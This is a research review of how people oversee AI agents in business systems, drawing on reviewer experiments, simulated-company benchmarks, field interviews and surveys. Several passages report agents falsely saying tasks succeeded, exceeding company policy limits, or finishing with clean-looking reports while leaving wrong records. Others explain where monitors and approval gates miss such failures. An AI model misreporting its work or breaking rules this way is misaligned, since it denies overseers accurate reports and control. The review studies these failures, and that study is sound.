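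Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways. For perceived oversight, participants rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had checked and how confident they were in the result. For behavioural oversight, the researchers recorded actions such as reading the code, reopening the requirements, running extra tests and questioning the agent. Effective oversight meant fixing the defect.

Participants readily identified the visible defects, but the three measures diverged on the silent ones. Participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 silent-defect cases, but fixed only 28 of the defects. They gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 to 34 of the 43 they missed.

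In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not expose the error, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance above zero and know something was wrong. The equivalent test for a refund reviewer is to open the order list.

A manager would learn little about the quality of a check by asking the reviewer how confident she is, because average confidence was almost the same for fixed and missed defects. Reviewers' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher for the task where they fixed the defect. But people who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not check more than others.

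Time was a better sign of good checking. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. Some of that difference must be time spent making the repair, so a slow approval does not prove that the person checked carefully. Gaze, heart rate and breathing, measured with smart glasses and a watch, did not reliably distinguish good checking from bad.

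Knowledge of the work seemed to matter more than familiarity with AI. Beginners in Python, the language used in the tasks, fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's concern that people who only supervise a job will lack the knowledge to do it well.

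### Do the remedies work?

Halfway through the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The table shows participants' progress on the silent defects before and after this feedback.

| Step reached | Before feedback (36 tasks) | After feedback (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
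| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

Participants checked about as often as before but understood more of what they found. Only the gains in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant. Every participant received feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. Still, a company can give its reviewers this kind of feedback cheaply by telling them which of their approvals turned out to be wrong.

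Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that one success can be enough to restore misplaced trust in the agent after a visible failure.

These results matter to companies that plan to keep reviewers alert by planting errors, though none of the experiments tested that directly. If alertness fades so quickly, an occasional planted refund would do little. The flight simulator results also suggest that planting errors at a steady rate might not help, since people did no better when the automation missed seven faults in every block than when it missed two. Irregular batches may work better, but that extrapolates from monitoring gauges to reviewing refunds.

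Users could avoid repeated approvals by writing rules in advance for what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares this with approving each action as it comes up. Although only 16 of the 94 people in the initial sample wrote rules, the rules clearly did worse. They blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the task required) than case-by-case approval did, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 40 points.

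Step-by-step approval was poor protection. People using it approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40%). People who wrote rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions that their rules referred back to them. This does not prove that writing rules made people more lenient, because the rules had already filtered which actions they saw. The result is also not evidence against fixed limits, such as the $200 refund ceiling, which need little attention once set.

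In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer on a person's behalf, with 48 participants working on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies that began with a plan, but participants did not become correspondingly better at stopping such an action once they could see it. Whether they stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that the situation needed their judgement. A refund agent has nobody to plan with, so the closest equivalent is for the company to decide which steps are permitted when it sets up the workflow.

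In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight web tasks themselves and supervised an agent's playback of eight others. The websites contained dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing an agent helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and increased their mental load. A refund reviewer may similarly spot a suspicious amount that the person handling the complaint would have missed, but overlook something else on the same screen.

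### From the laboratory to the refund queue

Experiments are good at isolating causes. Hossain and colleagues assigned people to different displays and gave them the same kinds of requests, so they could attribute differences in approval to what people saw. The miss rates are harder to apply to a company, mainly because the experiments contain so many errors. At the large retailer, 2% of refunds are wrong, but half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were forbidden, half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study were wrong, and two-thirds of the programming tasks began with defective code.

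A short experiment can't easily use a realistic error rate. At 33 seconds per decision, a participant gets through about 36 refunds in 20 minutes, the length of Hossain and colleagues' sessions. If 2% were wrong, about half of the participants would see no errors. Researchers therefore add errors, but finding them often gives participants a reason to stay alert that real reviewers lack. This suggests that real reviewers miss a larger share of errors than the experiments show.

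Other differences suggest the opposite. Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media, and a participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks felt too low-stakes to be worth much effort. An accounts clerk, by contrast, knows her company's customers and may have to answer for a bad payment. Over many weeks she may learn how the agent tends to behave, or she may grow bored, and researchers can't tell which from a session of an hour or less.

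How many errors people catch also depends on the type of work. Even within the programming experiment, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so no single detection rate could describe all the approvals in a company.

None of these experiments spent months following people who approve ERP or CRM transactions. A large company could run such a study by randomly assigning each reviewer one of two approval screens for 90 days. At 40 wrong refunds a day, the retailer's reviewers would face about 3,600 real errors in that time. To measure how many errors each group missed, the company would have to thoroughly recheck a random sample of the refunds that group approved.

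## Tests of AI agents in simulated business systems

The 2% error rate of the retailer's refund agent was an assumption. Researchers study how often agents make errors, and whether people could detect the errors, by running agents in simulated companies and examining the records they leave. In three such tests from 2026, every agent failed far more than 2% of the time, and many of the failures looked like finished work.

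### How a simulated company works

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a set of 507 tasks across five invented companies. AI agents serve the customers of an online shop, a hotel booking firm and a car insurer, and the employees of a bank and a consultancy. The shop has a database of 22 tables, 33 tools for reading or changing it, and a 945-word policy on matters such as refunds.

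For each task, software loads the same starting records and gives the agent the tools and the policy. A second language model plays the customer from a short brief. In one brief, the customer wants a membership upgrade to get free shipping and has a name and email address to give if asked. The simulated customer must not invent facts and can't see the database, so an agent that needs more information has to ask for it. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state, which the researchers worked out beforehand. The software then restores the starting records for the next attempt.

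The agent can take any route to the correct state, but it fails if it misses a change, enters a wrong value or alters anything else. For 477 of the tasks, the result depends only on the records. In the other 30, the agent's last message must also meet a condition, such as not revealing a hotel's confidential classification.

An agent's report of its actions can be wrong, so checking it is different from checking the records. In one task, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal program asked for write access after a promotion. The agent confirmed that he was entitled to it and requested the change. The access software returned an error because he already had read-only access. The agent should have removed the old access, granted the new one and opened a support ticket. It did none of these and told him, "I've updated your access accordingly." A manager reading only the conversation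 would think the request had succeeded.

A real company has no correct final state on file to compare with its records, so a reviewer at the mail-order company would have to work out for herself what the records should contain.

### Hidden side effects

In the $84 refund example, a business rule changed the customer's status without the agent's knowledge. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with such side effects in a practice copy of ServiceNow with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. Workflows are longer automations that can involve several steps and tables. Each of the 50 tasks takes about 13 tool calls and has company rules the agent must follow, such as never assigning one person more than three active incidents.

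One of these rules forbids assigning an asset to anyone whose security clearance is lower than the asset requires. Two hidden workflows make the rule easy to break. The first lowers an employee's clearance by one level if a new assignment leaves her with more than three assets. The second runs whenever a clearance changes and takes away any asset that now requires a higher clearance than she has.

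Suppose an employee with clearance 3 holds assets A and B, which require level 1, and C, which requires level 3. An agent has to give her D and E, which both require level 3. (The levels are invented, but the workflows are the real ones from the test.)

| Event | Her clearance | Her assets | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 3 | A, B, C | Clearance 3, so D and E seem allowed |
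| The agent assigns D | 3 | A, B, C, D | A success message |
| A workflow lowers her clearance because she has four assets | 2 | A, B, C, D | Nothing |
| A workflow removes assets that require level 3 | 2 | A, B | Nothing |
| The agent assigns E | 2 | A, B, E | A success message |

The employee has lost C and D and holds E in breach of the rule, but the agent would report that she has both new assets.

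Gupta and colleagues give each task two scores, G and V. G is 1 if the agent reaches the goal, or correctly reports that the goal is impossible, and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the agent breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. Task success is the average of G over all tasks. Task success under constraint is the average of G × (1 − V), so a task counts only if G is 1 and the agent broke no rule.

Each model worked under two conditions. In one, it received only the tools' responses. In the other, it also received the audit log entries for every change, including changes that hidden workflows made.

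| Model | Success, tool responses only | Success under constraint, tool responses only | Success, with audit log | Success under constraint, with audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With only tool responses, GPT-5.1 completed 11 of the 50 tasks and broke a rule in 10 of them. Sonnet 4.5 gained most from the audit log, going from 2 tasks completed within the rules to 15, but even with the log it broke a rule in 14 of the 29 tasks it completed. Agents generally did not try to undo violations. No model recognised the tasks that were impossible under the rules, although the instructions were to report such cases.

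An audit log can also be too long to use. A single ticket update produced 88 log entries across tables for the ticket, its service deadlines and its performance measurements. Gupta and colleagues had already excluded technical tables, where some actions cause hundreds more changes. Someone approving ticket updates could not read 88 entries for each update and would need to know which ones mattered.

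A company could instead have a model read the log. In a separate test, models reviewed 50 finished sequences of actions and had to name both the rule that was broken and the action responsible. GPT-5.1 was correct for 4% of the sequences when given tool responses and 42% when given the log. Models were usually accurate on sequences with one violation but struggled on those with several.

Models also could not reliably forecast side effects. Gupta and colleagues gave them a series of actions and asked which log entries each would produce. For the score, they divided the number of correct predictions by the number of distinct entries in either the prediction or the actual log. GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. An approval screen that showed only the agent's forecast of what a refund would change could therefore mislead the person approving the refund.

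A company could build its rules into the software so that it refuses forbidden assignments, but Gupta and colleagues reply that this is expensive and that many rules are temporary or apply only in some cases. A stronger objection to the tests is that experts studied the hidden workflows and designed sequences of actions to set them off. The scores therefore measure how badly agents handle such side effects, but not how often agents would encounter them in ordinary work.

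### Teaching agents the hidden rules

GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 date from late 2025. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models on 20 of the same 50 tasks. In an ordinary agent loop, GPT-5.6-Terra completed 11 tasks, 7 of them (35% of the 20) without breaking a rule. GPT-5.1's rate was 2%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the newer test had only 20 tasks, so each counts for five percentage points.

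Gao and colleagues then added a harness, which is software that surrounds a model and controls its inputs and actions. The harness turns the company's written policy into code that checks every proposed action and can allow it, block it or request more information. It also tracks the current records and known side effects.

The list of side effects starts empty. A model fills it by analyzing earlier runs, proposing hidden rules that might explain them and testing those rules in a fresh copy of the system. In one case, the earlier runs suggested that the software automatically raised the recorded cost of assets worth more than $10,000. Experiments with cheaper assets showed that the threshold was wrong and that the software altered the cost when it created the record.

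The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule. The share it completed at all is in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary loop | Harness before learning | Harness after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35% (55%) | 35% (35%) | 65% (65%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 20% (40%) | 25% (35%) | 70% (75%) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% (55%) | 30% (45%) | 75% (80%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% (50%) | 50% (55%) | 80% (85%) |

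Before learning, the harness gave only DeepSeek-V4-Pro much help. It stopped GPT-5.6-Terra from breaking any rules, but the model then completed fewer tasks. Most of the later improvement seems to come from knowledge of side effects. When Gao and colleagues removed that knowledge from the finished harness, GLM-5.3-Flash's safe completion rate fell from 75% to 40%. Removing the policy check lowered it only to 70%, a difference of one task.

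A human reviewer who hasn't been told that an employee's clearance has fallen will approve the next asset, and so will an automatic gate without that information. A list of known side effects could help both. Gao and colleagues compared the 54 facts their harnesses had learned with the real workflows and found that 49 were fully correct, while the other five left out some conditions. But the harnesses had learned from variants of the same ten kinds of task used to test them. A company would also need to run the experiments in a separate copy of its software, because they change records.

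### Replies that sound right

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) gives agents 555 tasks in nine areas, including retail, payments, travel and customer support. Each task has its own list of checks, which can cover which tools the agent must use, in what order and with what details, what it must tell the customer, what the final records must contain, and what it must not do. The agent succeeds at a task only if it passes every check.

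Of the sixteen systems tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, succeeding on 83.60% of tasks. GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning tied for last at 64.32%. All sixteen did worse on customer support, where they averaged 56.35%, than they did overall.

One failed payment task shows why the checks need to cover records. A simulated customer asked to pay $15.50 through PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly took the payment, sent a receipt, awarded 155 loyalty points and logged the transaction, as the task required. It also told the customer about the points. When the customer then asked for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools had not supplied, the agent wrongly said that it had made up its earlier result, and on a later turn it ran the whole checkout again.

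The agent passed the checks on its tool use because it had used the right tools with the right details, in the right order. It also passed the check on its statement that the purchase earned 155 points, which was correct. The language model that judged its replies did not flag that the agent had contradicted itself. The task failed only because the final loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155. Without a check on that balance, the task would have counted as a success despite the second payment. Only 200 of the 555 tasks check any final records, so similar duplicates could go unnoticed in other tasks.

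Banerjee and colleagues also calculated what four systems would have scored if graders had looked only at their replies. Grading this way overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, passed 371 of the 402 tasks that had a check on the reply. The other 153 tasks had no such check, so a grader who read only replies would have passed them all, for a total of 524 successes, or 94.4%. When every check counted, Gemini passed 464 tasks, so about one in nine of its apparent successes was a failure.

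The gap arises because the judge is given the customer's request and the agent's messages, but not the tool calls or the records, so an agent can pass by describing a refund it never issued. Adding only the check on required tool calls turned 45 to 50 apparent successes into failures for each system. Because the calculation automatically passes 153 tasks, the gap doesn't directly measure how often agents misreport their work.

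In most failures, the agent didn't do something it should have done, which alarms for forbidden actions would miss. In 165 tasks, the checks included at least one prohibition, such as not changing another customer's record. The systems respected every prohibition in 91.2% of their attempts at these tasks but fully succeeded in only 66.8%. Nemotron Super 3 had the best record on prohibitions, at 95.2%, yet came fourteenth overall. An agent that does too little breaks few rules but leaves required work, such as issuing a refund, undone.

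### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A company can't tell from one successful trial whether an agent will succeed the next time, so Li and colleagues ran every Thinkingbox task 20 times with each model. Each run started with the same request and records, but the agent's choices and the customer's later replies could vary.

The results include pass@1, the share of single attempts that passed, and pass^20, a stricter measure of the chance that 20 attempts at the same task all succeed. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.50% of single attempts but passed all 20 attempts on 241 tasks, or 47.53% of the total.

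If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of passing each task, it would almost never pass a given task 20 times in a row, because 0.665^20 is about 0.0003. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks. The table counts tasks by how many of the 20 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Single attempts passed | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
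| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but they would need different oversight. A company could test Opus 5 to find many of the tasks it tends to fail, then assign those to people. GPT-5.4 can do more of the tasks at least once, but it is unpredictable on two-thirds of them, so one successful test is little evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

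An agent that passes a task 20 times in a row may still fail it occasionally. If it fails 14% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of passing 20 attempts in a row. In a test with hundreds of tasks, an agent would probably fail occasionally at some of the tasks it passed every time.

GPT-6 Astra is newer and more consistent than GPT-5.4 but passed fewer single attempts. Li and colleagues ran these models at a medium reasoning setting and limited the length of each response, so higher settings might change the ranking. Coding skill is also a poor guide to performance on Thinkingbox. Eight of the models scored between 91% and 95% on HumanEval+, a test of short programming tasks, but between 19% and 67% on Thinkingbox.

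Banerjee and colleagues found the same kind of inconsistency on a smaller scale when they ran their test three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in the second round and 480 in the third, but 30 tasks had different results in the two rounds. A manager who compared only the totals would miss these changes. The model's average pass rate over the three rounds was 85.53%, but it passed only 78.20% of tasks in all three rounds.

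### Failures that end cleanly

Companies that can't check every record may look for signs of trouble, such as an unfinished conversation or an error message. Li and colleagues tested how well such signs work, using 121,680 attempts by 12 models. Of those attempts, 79,853 failed.

| What a monitor would see | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent marked the job as done and asked no further question | 84.86% |
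| It had also used a tool that changes records | 80.88% |
| In addition, the last tool response contained no explicit error | 67.24% |

A monitor that looked for all three signs would have accepted 53,697 failed attempts. Only 41,827 attempts succeeded, so even if all of them showed the three signs, more than half of the attempts the monitor accepted would have been failures. The proportion would be lower for the best models, because the 12 models included some that failed most of the time.

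These silent failures left many errors in the records. About 78% of failed attempts left a wrong value in some field, 25% omitted a required change, and 43% included a change the agent should not have made. Many attempts had more than one of these faults.

Sometimes the agent's action is wrong even though its report is accurate. A customer of the simulated insurer asked for more time to pay an overdue $210. The agent looked up her history, which showed two payment extensions in the past year, the most that company policy allowed her, but it still granted a third. Every tool call that changed a record succeeded, and the agent truthfully told her that she now had three extensions. A reviewer who read the complete conversation would miss the mistake unless he knew the limit.

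Warnings often appear earlier in a run. When Li and colleagues sorted failures by type, an average of 80% were classed as failures to recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search, and for Opus 5 the figure was 96%. These percentages partly reflect the sorting method, which gave this category priority when a failure showed several problems. Still, they suggest that a monitor should check the agent's whole trace, not just the last step.

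However, flagging every error would create a lot of extra work, because Opus 5 averaged 1.7 tool errors per attempt, including successful attempts. A useful alarm would have to distinguish errors the agent corrected from errors it ignored, such as the failed request for write access at the bank.

### How much review an agent needs

A measure called READY expresses reliability as the amount of a system's output that people must review to reach a set standard. Two systems with nearly equal accuracy can need different amounts of review, like the pair described earlier.

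Suppose a share e of an agent's work is wrong, and the company will tolerate errors in a share t. If people review a random share r of the work and correct every error in it, a share e(1−r) of all the work will still be wrong. To meet the company's standard, they must review at least 1 − t/e of the work.

On Thinkingbox, Opus 5 failed 33.5% of attempts. To cut errors to 5% of attempts, people would have to review a random 85% of its work. If software could send them only the wrong attempts, they would have to review 28.5%. The real figure depends on how well the company can predict which attempts are likely to be wrong, and this can differ between two agents with the same accuracy.

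The type of task is one indication of whether an agent will fail. If people took over the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never passed, about a fifth of the total, its success rate on the rest would be 84%. If they took over the 45 tasks that GPT-5.4 never passed, its rate would rise only to 72%. A live company would get lower rates because it must predict the hard tasks before seeing the results, and real requests rarely repeat exactly.

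The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error they see. If they caught only 80%, as the retailer's staff did with flagged refunds, reviewing all of Opus 5's work once would still leave 6.7% of it wrong, which misses the 5% standard. To meet the standard, the company would have to improve the agent, keep the hardest cases away from it or give reviewers better information.

### What the simulations leave out

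These tests use synthetic records, and often only a few of them. The largest of Thinkingbox's five databases has 231 rows. Li and colleagues also left out any case with more than one defensible outcome, because a program needs a single correct state to compare the result with. Real complaints are often harder to settle, for instance when a customer says a parcel arrived damaged and the courier denies it.

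The simulated customers make the agent's work easier in some ways. Those in Thinkingbox stay cooperative, keep the same goal and don't misremember their details. Simulated customers can also make mistakes. In an earlier run of CRM-Agent-Bench that isn't part of the main results, a customer who only wanted to know the status of an order invented a PIN when the agent asked for one. The agent tried the PIN 18 times. It also looked up the order and found that it had been delivered, but never told the customer.

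Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 replies from the simulated customer for unsupported or contradictory claims, and the models flagged 6.33% of the replies. Two people reviewed a sample of the flagged replies and agreed with only about half of the flags. Errors by the simulated customer therefore probably explain only a small part of the agents' failures.

None of the three tests includes a person who approves actions, watches totals or corrects records, so the failure rates measure how often agents err before review, not how many errors a reviewer would miss. Researchers could add real reviewers to a simulated company. The software already holds the correct outcome of each task, so it could count the errors the reviewers missed and the correct actions they blocked.

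Many of the researchers work for companies with an interest in the subject. Banerjee, Lan and Cao work for Salesforce, which sells agents of this kind, and they adapted some of their tasks from Salesforce's own published examples. Several of Li's co-authors work for Microsoft, and Gupta and colleagues work for Skyfall AI. All three teams have published code, so outsiders can repeat the tests and try newer models, but it is harder for them to judge whether the tasks resemble real work. Li and colleagues based theirs on confidential support cases from businesses, which outsiders can't compare with the simulated versions.

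## Field studies and surveys of companies using agents

The simulated companies had no human reviewers, and the experiments on reviewers were short. In field studies, researchers ask people who use agents at work how they supervise those agents. These studies show fairly well which controls companies set up, but they contain little data on how many wrong actions those controls stop.

### How developers supervise coding agents

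Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. They looked for experienced users, and 12 of the 17 worked with agents every day. All 17 saw a need to limit their agents in advance, but some put much more work into it than others. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another left the default settings unchanged. A third used an agent that a different team had set up. A refund reviewer would be in the same position, because an administrator configures the agent for her.

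Developers who planned with an agent drafted a design with it and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. Few then watched the agent work. Most never looked at its written reasoning during a run, and they noticed trouble through rough signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One developer found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, and that stopping it, rewriting the request and starting again worked better.

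Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small. Monitoring might reveal more on longer tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These percentages are approximate because a language model judged the traces.

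The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. They found an agent's code harder to follow than their own, and each time the agent fixed something, they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts. They coped by taking four shortcuts, each with a counterpart in a refund queue.

| Developers' shortcut | Counterpart in a refund queue |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as an account of what it did | Read the agent's stated reason instead of the payment records |
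| Treat passed tests as proof that the code is right | Assume a refund is right because the ERP accepted it |
| Skim the output, the reasoning or a summary of changes | Glance at the amount and the customer's name |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Approve a refund that depends on a tax rule the reviewer doesn't know |

The mismatched reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found and the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment give good reason to distrust the first two. One of the interviewed developers gave two agents the same request and felt safer when they agreed. This check helps only if the agents make different mistakes, but two agents that read the same out-of-date record will probably agree on the wrong answer.

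Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can examine everything an agent does. The developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations. This approach is sensible if the person can tell which work is risky. An $84 refund looks low-stakes, but the reviewer may not know that it will change the customer's status.

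Developers described their own habits in the interviews, and nobody checked their accounts against activity logs. The division into four forms of oversight also partly reflects the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run.

### Agents in live use

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of work. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and ran an online survey of people who build them. The survey drew 306 responses, and the researchers kept the 86 that described systems in live use or in a pilot. These systems came from 26 fields, most commonly technology, finance and corporate services.

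The best-known results are that 68% of the agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes and that 74% rely mainly on human evaluation. Every question was optional, and far fewer than 86 people answered these two. Pan and colleagues also print the full questionnaire.

The 68% figure is based on 60 answers. Pan and colleagues describe the limit as "at most" ten steps in some places and "fewer than" ten in others. Of the agents, 47% ran for fewer than five steps. Even a short run can do damage. The mail-order company's agent needs three tool calls for a refund, so with a ten-step limit it could finish three refunds before anyone saw the first. The 68% figure also doesn't measure how carefully the person looks when the agent stops.

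The 74% comes from only 31 answers. Even if these people were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 86%. The question asked them to tick every method already in their system that gave them confidence in the quality of its output. The human methods on the list were expert review, checking citations by hand, crowdsourced evaluation and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. The 74% ticked at least one of these, and 52% ticked a method in which a model does the checking. Because people could tick several methods, their answers can't show which one they depend on most. Someone who tested an agent once before launch could also tick a human method, even if nobody reviews the agent's daily work.

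Respondents named the main users of 67 systems. In 62 of these, the main users were people, who at least see an answer. The other five mainly served other software, where people could most easily miss an embedded action. The survey is therefore better evidence about assistants that employees and customers use directly than about automation that runs in the background.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 fixed the sequence of steps in advance and let the agent choose only how to carry out each one. One team's agent investigated outages but could not change the live system, so it wrote reports for engineers. Another agent proposed actions that engineers carried out. Some teams let agents make changes only in a separate copy of the system, where fixed rules checked the changes before they went live.

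Two teams had a model score its confidence in each response. They sent the low-scoring responses to experts and also checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The retailer could do the same with its refunds. Even so, a team whose agent prepared insurance approvals learned of some mistakes only later, through lost money or delays for patients.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and set out to study successful deployments, so a company whose agent had mishandled its accounts would have had little reason to take part. The results are also a year old and come from teams using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Companies may now let newer agents run for longer. Pan and colleagues advise treating the findings as evidence of how teams approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

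### Review gates at a banking software company

Zafin makes software that banks use to set prices and negotiate deals with clients. In *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026), its staff describe using its own agent platform, AIOS, for 49 changes to two of its products. The changes were requests for new features, so the agents wrote code and did not alter any bank customer's account.

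The platform has three approval gates, where a person can review the incoming request, the agent's plan, and the finished result. The person can send the work back at any gate. Riskier changes get more review. When something is ambiguous, the agent can ask a question, and the work pauses until someone answers.

People intervened an average of 2.9 times per request, with a median of 2. The average was 3.0 for the pricing software and 2.6 for the negotiation software. A request took an average of 7.8 cycles of work by agents and people, so a person stepped in roughly once every two or three cycles.

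The count of interventions doesn't distinguish between steering the agent, clarifying the request and correcting a mistake. Two interventions could be two serious errors caught by a reviewer or two easy questions from the agent. Daya and colleagues do not report how often reviewers sent work back at a gate, how long they spent on it, or how many faulty changes got through. They state that privacy, access and audit controls stayed intact throughout, but give no measurements to support this.

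All six authors work for Zafin, including its chief technology officer and chief product officer, so they have an interest in showing that the platform works. Their headline result, an average 53% saving in effort, relies on developers' estimates of how much effort the work would have taken without AIOS. They acknowledge that this is not a controlled comparison and that they did not measure code quality. The study is good evidence that a company can put three gates into real work and still believe it is saving time, but it provides little evidence about whether the gates catch errors.

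### Why approval rates reveal little

None of these studies measures how often people approve an agent's actions, interrupt them or let the software approve them automatically. A company could easily collect these figures from its own approval gate, but they would be hard to interpret.

Take the retailer again, with 40 wrong refunds among 2,000, and suppose reviewers never reject a correct one. The approval rate would then depend on the share of errors they catch:

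| Wrong refunds caught | Refunds approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 1,960 | 98% |
| 20 | 1,980 | 99% |
| None | 2,000 | 100% |

Perfect reviewers and reviewers who approve everything without reading it differ by only two percentage points, a difference that a small change in the agent's own error rate could hide.

Interruptions are just as ambiguous. If employees rarely stop an agent, it may be working well, or they may not be watching.

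### What one vendor documents

Companies that buy an agent can also look at what its vendor has published about oversight. The AI Agent Index has a separate entry for each product it covers, and its entry for ServiceNow's agents is titled *AI Agents*.

| Subject | What the entry lists |
|---|---|
| Approval | The agent can ask the user before it continues |
| Monitoring | A panel of decision logs that covers several agents; some of the agent's reasoning and data sources |
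| Emergency stop | The same sentence about reasoning and data sources, with no way to stop the agent |
| Access | Settings for who can find or start the agent and which data it can reach |
| Containment, risks evaluated, internal safety results, outside testing | "None found" for all four |
| Reporting security flaws | A programme exists |

"None found" means that the index's researchers found no documentation, so ServiceNow may do tests that it doesn't publish. An administrator may also be able to switch an agent off, even though the entry leaves that field blank. Still, a buyer who relied on this entry would learn that approval is available, but not how often the agents make mistakes or whether anyone outside the company has tested them. The entry covers only one of the 13 enterprise products in the index, and other vendors may publish more or less.

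### What managers say in surveys

Surveys reach far more companies than interviews do, but they record what respondents believe about company policy, which may differ from what happens in practice. Many survey sponsors also sell related products.

*Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) reports a survey by Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring IT systems. In the survey, 77% of respondents said their organisation did not want AI to make operational decisions without human approval. Only one in five organisations ran automated IT operations at the time, so most of these respondents were probably describing a system they did not yet have. Ninety per cent wanted agents to run IT operations autonomously within two years, and it is unclear how many would still require approval once they had thousands of decisions a day to review.

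Harvard Business Review Analytic Services also found caution in an earlier survey of 603 business and technology leaders, conducted in July 2025 and sponsored by Amazon Web Services and Workato, an automation company. Fortune (2025) reported that 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or to work outside their core processes. But issuing an $84 refund is a routine task, and a leader who gave either answer could still have an agent that pays customers without review.

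Other surveys suggest that many companies lack the means to supervise their agents. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages, while 56% can't measure the quality of the agents' output. Without that measurement, a company can't work out how many errors its reviewers miss. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) describes a VentureBeat survey in which 21% of companies could not stop an agent's runaway spending in real time. This spending was the cost of running the agent, such as its use of a paid model, not money the agent pays out.

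### Can trust fall by 19 points in a month?

VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, surveys its readers and panel members every month. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents allowed some production changes without human review or were building systems to do so within a year, down from 75% in July.

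A production change here means releasing new code or a system change into live use, not changing a customer's record. A company could therefore require a person to approve every release and still let its agent issue refunds unchecked. The 56% also combines current practice with plans, as the August answers show.

| Answer in August | All 140 respondents | Respondents at companies with agents |
|---|---|---|
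| Already allow it for some low-risk agents or changes | 27% | 32% |
| Building toward it within 12 months | 20% | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future | 35% | 42% |
| Unsure | 2% | 2% |
| Do not use autonomous agents | 16% | Not applicable |

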